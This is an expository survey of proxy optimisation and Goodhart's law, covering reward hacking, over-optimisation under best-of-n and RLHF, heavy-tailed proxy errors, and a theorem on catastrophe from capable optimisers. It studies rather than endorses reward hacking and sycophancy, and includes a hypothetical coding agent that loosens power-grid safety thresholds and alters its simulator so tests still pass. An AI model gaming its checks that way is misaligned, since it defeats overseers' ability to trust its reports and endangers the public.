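Full optimisation sends all omitted features to their minimum, so Minimal Balance implies that the result will be worse than the best possible state, and Actual Balance implies that it will be worse than the starting state. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails from (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

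Neither condition depends on how much better one state is than another. Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states, and Actual Balance only a ranking. But merely rescaling the payoff can make compactness fail, as the version with a floor shows.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion, though. The condition is that losing an omitted feature would be worse than the present, and the theorem adds that optimisation will lose it. Whether a given proxy is dangerous therefore depends on whether the condition holds in that case. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. Actual Balance holds if the department's papers now have some significance and no quantity of insignificant papers would make up for losing it. It would not hold if the papers were already worthless, because there would be no significance to lose. His general argument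 for the condition is that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so removing everything a proxy omits would probably be a mistake. This is plausible for research or health but weaker where the present state is very bad.

### When a proxy is still worth using

Where the true payoff is costly to measure, a proxy that falls short of the ideal may still be the best choice. Neth defines two measures of what it costs:

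- ideal proxy loss = highest feasible true payoff − true payoff at the proxy's optimum
- actual proxy loss = true payoff at the start − true payoff at the proxy's optimum

In the happiness example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) from (2, 2).

Suppose that measuring and maximising the true payoff directly reduces the net payoff by m. This is better than fully optimising the proxy whenever m is below 2.40. Starting from (3, 3), doing nothing is also better than optimising the proxy, so the direct approach is best only if m is below 0.64, and doing nothing is best otherwise. Starting from (2, 2), optimising the proxy is better than doing nothing, and it is the best choice whenever m exceeds 2.40.

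Both measures assume that optimisation runs to the end. An optimiser that stopped at (3.58, 3) would reach a true payoff of 6.58, within 0.06 of the maximum, without measuring beauty. How far an optimiser can go before harm begins depends on its route, and the theorem makes no assumptions about that route.

### Ways out, tested in the same model

According to decision theory's representation theorems, anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising some utility function. One axiom is that a person who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. Someone who follows the axioms instead of writing down a proxy can still leave something out, because the axioms require preferences to be consistent, and a consistent preference can be for the wrong thing. For example, an optimiser that ranks states by happiness alone satisfies every axiom and still ends at (4.25, 0).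 Requiring a machine to learn a person's preferences doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Neth points out that learning someone's preferences amounts to learning their utility function.

**Holding the omitted features still.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that proxy gains become true gains if the optimiser cannot change anything that the proxy omits. In the happiness example, fixing y at 3 takes the world from (3, 3) to (3.58, 3) and no further. This is safe, but somebody has to know which features to hold still. A NeurIPS referee added that it can be undesirable. If a growing tree's height is an omitted feature, the machine has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height fixed.

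**Changing the proxy.** A designer can also revise the proxy as the world changes. Without further assumptions this doesn't help much, because an optimiser might destroy much of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before anybody could react. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch the optimiser off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get better results by assuming that the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people respond.

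Their method relies on the sensitivity of each feature, which is the gain in true payoff per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂u/∂s_i) / (∂c/∂s_i)

In this expression, u is the true payoff, c is the resource cost and s_i is the value of feature i. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive features, small steps raise the true payoff. If the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive feature, with the true trade-off between them, and everything else stays fixed, repeated revision leads to the best possible state.

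In the ranking system, this brings the total close to its maximum of 20 after two proxies. Revenue and quality start at 3 and are the most sensitive features, while diversity and well-being start at 6 and are the least sensitive. A first proxy of revenue and diversity brings both to 5.24 and the total to 19.49. A second proxy of quality and well-being brings both to 4.74 and the total to 19.97.

The designer, however, has to know which features are the most and least sensitive, which requires knowing the true payoff. Both Neth and a NeurIPS referee raise this objection. In the ranking system, the original proxy left out well-being because it was hard to measure, yet the second revision includes it. The method would suit a designer who could measure any feature with some effort but could not measure all of them continuously. It does not help with a feature that nobody can measure.

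**Stopping when things get worse.** Neth more modestly suggests maximising the best available proxy and stopping when the world starts to get worse overall. This requires knowing only whether the true payoff is rising or falling. On the route in the table, the optimiser stops at (3.58, 3). Starting from (2, 2), it stops at (4, 2) with a payoff of 6.

A delay can undo much of this. If people notice the decline from (3.58, 3) only after happiness has risen by another half unit, the world has already reached about (4.08, 1.60), where the true payoff is 5.7, below its starting value of 6. The decline may also have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster, in which case stopping the optimiser would achieve nothing. And the method assumes that people can switch the system off.

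A similar remedy is to limit the optimiser's power in advance, which doesn't require anyone to notice the decline. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a different model to prove that the right limit on an AI system's capabilities can avert catastrophe and still leave the system useful.

### The same problem in employment contracts

Long before this, economists had studied how employees respond to incomplete measures of their work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes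 answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks and bears a personal cost for it. The employer sees only noisy measures of some tasks and chooses how strongly to reward them. With one measured and one unmeasured task, and a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker withdraws for each additional unit of measured effort. (In the original notation, d is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the worker's cost.) If B₁ and B₂ are both 10 and the tasks do not interfere, the best bonus rate is 10. It falls to 5 if each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, and to zero if it displaces a whole unit. If teaching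 basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, d is negative and the bonus rate should be higher than 10. If the worker minds risk, noise in the measure lowers the best rate further.

A bonus can be worse than no incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose work is worthless if done without care, but the homeowner can measure only punctuality. They assume that the contractor will work a certain amount for a fixed wage, say eight hours, and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The homeowner can then ask for five hours of careful work and three spent on keeping to schedule. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour of speed worth more to the contractor than an hour of care, so the contractor spends all the time on speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

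Unlike an optimiser that cares only about the proxy, the contractor will do unrewarded work on request. The employer can therefore protect the unmeasured task by weakening the reward for the measured one, though this reduces total effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with a strong incentive and another the remaining tasks with a weak one.

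Some facts about firms fit the theory. Electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents on commission, where individual sales were hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. But firms and franchises also differ in other ways, so these facts do not show that the theory's mechanism caused the patterns.

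### Is under-investment inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems and draw a much stronger conclusion. They claim that any optimised AI system will put too little effort into the qualities that its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. They list five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
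2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
3. The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited budget of effort.
5. Tools create new dimensions of quality, both singly and in pairs.

Their main result uses only the first four, together with a further assumption that they call behavioural regularity. The system acts as if it gave each quality a weight and divided its effort to maximise the weighted total, with diminishing returns to effort on each quality. If w is the true importance of a quality and r is its weight in the evaluation, the system's own weight is

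- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)w for a quality that it does not cover

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to the designer's aims, which the system has partly adopted. The evaluation adds weight to all the qualities it covers, and only to those. With a fixed budget, the extra effort on covered qualities leaves the uncovered ones with less than they should receive.

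In an example with two equally important qualities, one of them covered, w and r equal 1, the budget is 100 and returns equal the square root of effort. The best division is 50 and 50, for a total value of 14.14. At λ = 0.5, the system's weights are 1 and 0.5, and it divides its effort 80 to 20, for a value of 13.42, a loss of about 5%. At λ = 0.1, the division is about 55 to 45 and the loss is just over 0.1%, so distortion can be inevitable in this theory and still be too small to matter. As λ approaches 1, the uncovered quality gets almost no effort, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

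The result needs the axioms about the limited budget and the response to evaluation, but it depends mostly on behavioural regularity. The axiom of finite evaluation is not enough without it. Suppose an evaluation adds the two qualities together with their correct weights and reports the total. It satisfies the axiom because it gives one number for two qualities, yet a system that maximises it will divide its effort 50 to 50. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by arguing that a single score can guide a system in only one direction. But the designer's aim in their model is itself a single weighted total, so one direction is enough if it is the right one. The harm comes from giving some quality no weight, which the additional assumption builds in. Evaluators of real systems often miss qualities, so the result may well apply widely, but it does not cover every finite evaluation.

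The evaluation here is fixed and only the system responds, so the "equilibrium" does not reflect a designer's best choice, as it does in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. If the designer could shrink r towards zero, the system's weights would become proportional to the true ones and the distortion would vanish without reducing total effort, because the budget of effort does not depend on the reward. In the employment model, by contrast, a worker with a weaker incentive works less.

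Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion is smaller when qualities improve together, for example when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. Their formula also predicts errors in qualities the evaluation does cover. If human raters reward pleasing answers more than the designer would, r exceeds w for user satisfaction and the system over-invests in it, which would produce sycophancy.

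The fifth axiom matters only for a separate claim, that coverage shrinks as AI systems gain tools. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation with five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. The share covered tends to zero whenever the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang infer that the harm must grow as well, but their main result shows only that some loss occurs, and a count of uncovered qualities doesn't measure how much each one matters. A hundred unchecked pairs of tools that rarely interact could do less damage than one unchecked pair the system uses all day.

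## Theory of optimisation pressure: when a correlated proxy stops helping

An incomplete proxy does harm by diverting resources from whatever it leaves out, but a proxy can also fail when there is no shared resource to divert. It may track the true payoff well among the actions a learner usually takes, yet give its highest scores to rare actions that are bad. Whether this matters depends on optimisation pressure, or how hard a learner or selection process searches for high-scoring actions.

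### Picking the best of many

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives a small example in which an AI system produces one of three answers to a question.

| Answer | How often it appears | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward. Answer C has far more of this feature than the other answers. Because C is rare, the proxy tracks true quality well in ordinary use, with a correlation of 0.88.

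A simple way to apply pressure is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The system keeps C if C appears at all, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It keeps B only if every answer is B, which has a probability of 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise it keeps A. The expected true quality is therefore

0.4 (1 − 0.98ⁿ) + 0.9 (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| Answers generated (n) | Chance of keeping C | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
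|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.618 | 0.843 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The early gains come from replacing B with A, and by n = 4 the system has made nearly all of them. After that, more search mostly replaces A with C, which raises the score by 0.02 but lowers the quality by 0.5. From n = 19 onwards, the system would do better to pick an answer at random.

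Gans studies pressure that comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The model that best balances score against penalty gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. λ is the strength of the penalty, so a small λ means strong pressure. In the example, average quality rises from 0.82 at λ = 0.1 to a peak of 0.86 near λ = 0.035, then drops to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005. It approaches 0.4 as λ goes to zero.

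Optimisation pressure does no harm by itself; the damage comes from the way the proxy's error varies between answers. Gans proves that if the proxy score equals the true quality, this kind of training never lowers average quality, however small λ is. The same is true if every score is too high by a constant, even one as large as 100, because the ranking and the gaps between answers stay the same, so the system makes the same choices as it would with a perfect proxy. In the harmful example, no score is wrong by more than 0.28, but the errors differ between answers.

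The constant has to be added once to each complete answer or run. A program might get a reward of 5 for finishing a task in 10 steps and 3 for dawdling for 100 steps. If a designer adds 0.1 for every step, finishing will score 6 and dawdling will score 13.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the true payoff and still safe under any amount of pressure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to discover when one exists. They compare policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

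J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the two functions. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a change that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the two reward functions are unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen but earns half the true reward.

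Ignoring small differences in value can likewise be safe or unsafe. A proxy that values all three rooms equally never scores a worse result above a better one if the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe cases become unsafe once the robot can randomise. Under the proxy that omits the kitchen, a robot that always cleans just the attic gets a proxy reward and a true reward of 1 each. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, gets a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but nearly halves the true reward.

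Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every pair of rewards. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the learner can make small adjustments to its behaviour in every direction, and two rewards trade off any two things differently, some adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other. A pair is then unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The problem remains even among policies that already score well on the proxy.

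Useful unhackable proxies exist when the learner can choose only from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result by adding that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, any reward that distinguishes between any of the policies ranks them all in one order or its exact reverse, so a proxy cannot treat some policies as equal while still ranking others. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for learners that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, but finds no such guarantee for finite lists in that setting.

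Hackability is a strict test, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if some change in policy would raise the proxy but lower the true reward, even if a particular learner might never make that change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition only to the best policy under the proxy and a reference policy. In the three-answer example, comparing a random answer with the best of five shows no hacking, but comparing it with the best of a hundred does.

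### The geometry of a wrong turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically when an optimiser will take one of these harmful steps. The paper treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far the policy lies in that direction.

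A region with two coordinates, x and y, is enough to show the effect. Neither can be negative, x + y can be at most 7, and x + 2y can be at most 10. The true reward is 3x + 4y and the proxy is y, so their directions differ by about 37°. An optimiser starts at (6, 0) and always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point reached | Proxy | True reward | Angle between the last leg and the proxy's direction |
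|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 0 | 18 | start |
| (6, 1) | 1 | 22 | 0° |
| (4, 3) | 3 | 24 | 45° |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 20 | 63° |

While the optimiser is free to move straight towards higher proxy scores, the true reward rises too. At (6, 1) it reaches a side of the region and must slide along it, giving up one unit of x for each unit of y, but the true reward still rises. From (4, 3) it gives up two units of x for each unit of y, and the true reward begins to fall.

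The true reward rises as long as the optimiser moves in a direction within 90° of the true reward's. A designer who doesn't know the true reward may still know that its direction lies within some angle θ of the proxy's. If the optimiser moves within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, it is also within 90° of the true reward's. Karwowski and colleagues therefore propose stopping as soon as the optimiser's direction differs from the proxy's by more than 90° − θ.

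With θ = 37°, the limit is 53°, and the optimiser stops at (4, 3), the best point in the region. A more cautious designer who allows for θ = 50° has a limit of 40°, and the optimiser stops at (6, 1), with a true reward of 22. A designer who wrongly believes that θ is 20° lets it continue to (0, 5). The guarantee therefore depends on how well the designer knows θ, and someone who knows little about the true reward may have no good way to bound θ. In larger problems, the designer must also exclude differences between the rewards that no policy can affect before measuring the angle.

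### Rare, very large errors

The geometric account concerns the limits on what a policy can do, while another body of theory starts from how quickly large errors in the proxy become rare. Normally distributed errors have light tails, meaning the chance of an error falls extremely fast as its size increases. With heavy tails, the chance falls slowly, so a few errors are huge.

Suppose an action's true payoff is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the proxy adds an independent error. When the learner sees a score of x, the error is x − 1 if the action is good and x + 1 if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the action is good equal the probability density of the first error divided by that of the second. The table uses a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and a heavy-tailed error whose probability density falls with the cube of the error's size.

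| Proxy score | Odds of a good action, normal error | Odds of a good action, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 400 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 | about 500 million to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 100 | practically certain | 1.06 to 1 |

With the normal error, a higher score is always better evidence that the action is good. But with the heavy-tailed error, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from a huge error, and huge errors are about equally common for good and bad actions. A learner that waits for such a score does hardly better than one that picks at random, and much worse than one that accepts a score of 3.

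Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that heavy-tailed error can also defeat the penalty for moving away from a system's original behaviour. Suppose that, for any large t, one output in t² scores above t, so one in a trillion scores above a million. If the system shifts 0.1% of its behaviour to those outputs, its average score rises by at least about 1,000, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence from its original behaviour, the quantity penalised, is only about 0.02. The system may be no more useful than before, since 99.9% of its behaviour is unchanged. With a normal error, outputs this rare score only about 7, so the same shift raises the average by about 0.007. To gain much, the system has to change its behaviour more broadly, which also raises the true payoff when the error is light-tailed and independent of that payoff. Kwa and colleagues found that the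 reward models they tested had tails consistent with light-tailed error.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law*, drop the strong assumption that errors are independent of true payoffs. They call Goodhart's law benign if the proxy and the true payoff still rise together at very high scores. It is weak if the relation disappears, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong if the relation reverses, so that further optimisation does harm. They find that when the true payoff and the error both have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change which kind of effect occurs. When the error has a heavy tail, dependence can matter, and they construct a case in which over-optimisation occurs.

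These results describe what happens as scores grow without limit, but a proxy with bounded scores can also fail. In the three-answer example, no error is large, but the answer with the most inflated score is also the worst, so strong pressure leads to a worse result than no pressure.

### Four curves and the search for the turning point

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four ways in which the average true payoff can change as pressure increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Each of the four can occur with answers A, B and C if we change only their true qualities and keep their frequencies and proxy scores the same.

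| Shape of the curve | True quality of B, A and C (lowest to highest score) | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| falls | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| rises, then falls | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| falls, then rises | 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

In the last row, a designer who tried n = 4 would see quality drop and might abandon a proxy that works well at n = 100.

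The list is complete only if true quality changes direction no more than once as the proxy score rises. Adding an excellent fourth answer that appears once in ten thousand tries and has the highest proxy score would make the original curve rise, fall and rise again. A designer who sees quality fall therefore can't be sure it will keep falling.

The proxy scores are the same in every row, so nobody can tell from them alone which curve applies. Maier, Maier and David (2025) stress this point in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI systems can neither specify exactly what they want nor train a system to satisfy a specification exactly, so some gap between intention and behaviour always remains. Without a mathematical description of this gap, they say, nobody can distinguish it from the kind that leads to strong Goodhart failure or locate the breaking point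 in advance. They conclude that there must be a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

The breaking point is hard to locate from proxy scores alone, but measuring true quality can help. A developer who carefully judges 100 random answers from the three-answer system has an 87% chance of seeing C at least once, and could then work out that n = 4 is best. If C appeared once in a million answers, 100 judgements would almost certainly miss it, but the harm would also not appear until the system searched through far more answers.

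Maier and colleagues also suggest that strong failure is plausibly the default, which is harder to support. Being unable to rule out a dangerous kind of error doesn't show that it is common, and their argument includes no estimate of how often real errors take that form. A limit may still be justified without this claim, because a small chance of an irreversible disaster could be reason enough.

### A short description and a very capable agent

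Marklund and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect the worst outcome. Their agent has an exact model of its environment and chooses the policy that maximises a reward its designer fixed in advance. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

They judge this agent against two benchmarks. One is the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is an equally capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward, and it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these benchmarks.

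Their main theorem says how much information about the designer's wishes a reward must contain to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest version, each possible outcome is safe with probability p, and the agent's environment makes each outcome attainable with probability a. The designer has to write the reward without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. To achieve a safe outcome with probability V, the reward must contain at least

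(1/a) × [ V log₂(V/p) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − p)) ] bits

The expression in square brackets is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence. If one outcome in a million is safe and the designer wants a 50% chance of safety, it comes to about 9 bits. That would be enough if every outcome were attainable. But the agent will take the highest-scoring outcome it can reach, so the designer effectively needs a ranked list of safe outcomes long enough to include an attainable one. If only one outcome in a billion is attainable, the list has about a billion entries and the reward must contain about 9 billion bits. A reward containing a million bits would give less than a 0.02% chance of safety.

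Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass, and a catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

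The theorem depends on several strong assumptions, including that random behaviour is much safer than a random outcome. This is reasonable if most simple actions leave the world roughly as it is, while most conceivable arrangements of the world would be terrible for people. But the simple version of the theorem assumes this difference in safety, so it doesn't show that the difference exists in the real world.

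The size of the requirement also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Nine billion bits is about a gigabyte, a small file in machine learning. Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one real outcome might take terabytes and that a designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. That much data would be prohibitive, but their figures are illustrations rather than estimates from data.

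The main theorem's most important assumption is that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other, so the designer can't use general rules. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value. They expect the requirement to stay large, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together, which makes a group about as hard to reach as a single outcome.

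This is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones. If a group contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time. For such groups, the requirement drops from 9 billion bits to about 14. The requirement therefore depends heavily on whether human values divide the future into broad categories that a capable agent can nearly always reach. "Everybody stays alive" seems to be such a category, but it includes many miserable futures, so it would need many more conditions before every future in it was acceptable.

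The theorem also does not cover cases where the designer can revise the reward after seeing what the agent does. Marklund and colleagues suggest such revision as a remedy, along with agents that ask the designer about outcomes they are unsure of. They leave open whether the theorem applies to systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning, since these systems may not maximise anything exactly.

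Their other remedy is to limit the agent, and they prove a result about this that they call Goldilocks' law. The limited agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then shifts its probabilities towards those with higher proxy rewards, using the same exponential rule as in Gans's example. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which this agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that the policies it starts with sometimes differ in true value, so that the agent can gain by shifting its probabilities slightly in response to even a slight hint about which are better.

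The theorem establishes that a good combination exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one or guarantee that a given proxy will help. The three-answer system is a small example of both parts of the argument, since weak pressure raises its quality from 0.74 to 0.86 and extreme pressure lowers it to 0.4.

### Do incentives always push a proxy away from its goal?

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) claim that a single mechanism underlies failures of this kind in brains, markets, bureaucracies and evolution. They describe a regulator that has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. The regulator may be a government, a market or a population of peahens choosing mates. The agents need not have intentions. In their account of addiction, for example, the agents are patterns of brain activity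 that compete for reinforcement.

In Hanoi in 1902, French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials switched to paying one cent per tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, which could still breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty and released them when the scheme ended, so the city ended up with more rats.

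According to John and colleagues, a pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Killing a rat earned the bounty and served the goal, while cutting off its tail and letting it go earned only the bounty. Agents under pressure look for the easiest way to raise the proxy, which often does little for the goal. Where agents are passive, random variation and selection will eventually produce such methods too.

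Oliver Braganza, who also co-wrote the later article, had already argued in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target.

Pressure does not guarantee failure. John and colleagues list several things that can hold it back:

- Some signals cannot be faked, because the quality they indicate is what produces them.
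- A proxy can inflate and remain informative, as exam grades can if every pupil's grade rises but the better pupils still get higher ones.
- A regulator may tolerate some noise in the proxy.
- A regulator that itself faces competition or selection may have to correct a bad proxy or disappear.

They expect the worst failures where regulators face few such constraints, as in some human institutions.

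John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal, but results can improve even as the two diverge. When the three-answer system goes from one answer to the best of four, the correlation between score and quality among the answers it keeps falls from 0.88 to 0.26, yet average quality rises by 0.1. The correlation falls because selection has already removed most of the B answers that the proxy correctly scored low, so most of the remaining differences in score are between good answers and bad ones with inflated scores. A weakening correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a regulator should abandon its proxy.

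The claim that pressure always arises also depends heavily on what counts as a complex system. If it means any system with an easy route to the proxy that bypasses the goal, the claim is close to true by definition. If it means a system with many parts, there may be exceptions, since a complicated system might still reward the right actions most. In the version of the three-answer system where quality rises throughout, the proxy is imperfect but more selection always helps. John and colleagues could reply that real agents invent new actions, and that some of these will exploit the proxy if there are enough of them. They describe the link between complexity and failure as a hypothesis that nobody has rigorously tested.

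Published replies disagree with John and colleagues on several points. According to one, neither runaway sexual selection nor the race of newborn marsupials to reach a teat is an example of proxy failure. According to another, academic metrics have failed in worse ways than John and colleagues describe, because different participants compound each other's failures.

A further reply is that heuristics, the simple rules people use to make decisions, also rely on proxies, but feedback doesn't make them fail. This is perhaps because the goals of regulator and agents are aligned when a heuristic succeeds. For example, a shopper may choose a melon by its smell. The melons don't respond to the shopper's rule, so smell remains an equally good guide. If growers began to breed melons for smell alone, the rule could fail in the same way as the bounty on rat tails.

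Lack of feedback removes only one danger, however. In the three-answer system, the answers don't respond to the proxy either, and the system fails only because it searches through too many of them. If a few melons smell strongest because they are starting to rot, a shopper who smells four will usually choose well, but one who smells a hundred will probably take home a rotten one.

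## Simulated evolution of rewards in solitary learners

The theory so far has taken the proxy as given, but in animals natural selection sets it. In computer simulations of learners that live alone, without rivals, selection favours whichever reward makes the learner most successful, and this is often not the reward that measures success most accurately. Rewards may therefore not come to match fitness even over many generations, although animals whose rewards lead them into harmful choices leave fewer offspring.

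### Why selection does not simply copy fitness

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain this with a small model. An animal can accept an option, such as a meal, or reject it. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, but it has only rough estimates of both. Reproducing has a utility of 1, and the act of eating has a utility y of its own, which selection can adjust. The animal accepts when

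y + (estimate of p) − (estimate of q) > 0

Suppose eating raises an animal's chance of reproducing from 0.80 to 0.85. The animal knows nothing about famines, so it estimates its chance as 0.78 with the meal and 0.80 without. If it cared only about reproducing, it would refuse the meal. If it also had a taste for food worth 0.05, it would correctly accept. The same taste would harm an animal with perfect knowledge, because it would then accept a meal guarded by a dangerous rival that lowered its chance from 0.80 to 0.76. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that, in general, the value placed on food itself should be zero only if the animal processes its information flawlessly.

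Selection could improve the estimates instead, but this is much harder. A mutation can easily make carrots taste a little better, whereas built-in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require a far more complicated change to the brain. An animal also has too few offspring to learn from births alone, a point Samuelson and Swinkels credit to the economist Arthur Robson.

An animal's taste for an act only has to account for the part of the act's value that the animal does not understand. For example, an animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need to enjoy courtship itself.

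The best utilities can also depend on which options are present. An animal may judge the danger of a hunting trip well but wrongly assume that food will stay plentiful, because famines are hard to predict. A high reward for meat would send it on hunts that it rightly fears, and a low one would let it pass up meat within reach. It does better with a moderate reward for eating meat, plus a displeasure at leaving meat uneaten that arises only when meat is present. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that selection may even have given people one utility for making choices and another for experiencing the results. That would explain why people routinely expect more from a choice than they get.

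### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question into a search problem. They fix a learner, a range of environments, a set of candidate reward functions and a measure of fitness. Each candidate drives the learner through many simulated lifetimes, in environments drawn at random from the range. The optimal reward function is the candidate whose learner achieves the highest average fitness:

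r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the history of one lifetime spent learning from r, F(h) is its fitness, and E averages over environments and over chance events within a lifetime. The formula does not include the amount of reward the learner collects. The learner still matters because it helps produce h, so different learners in the same world may need different rewards.

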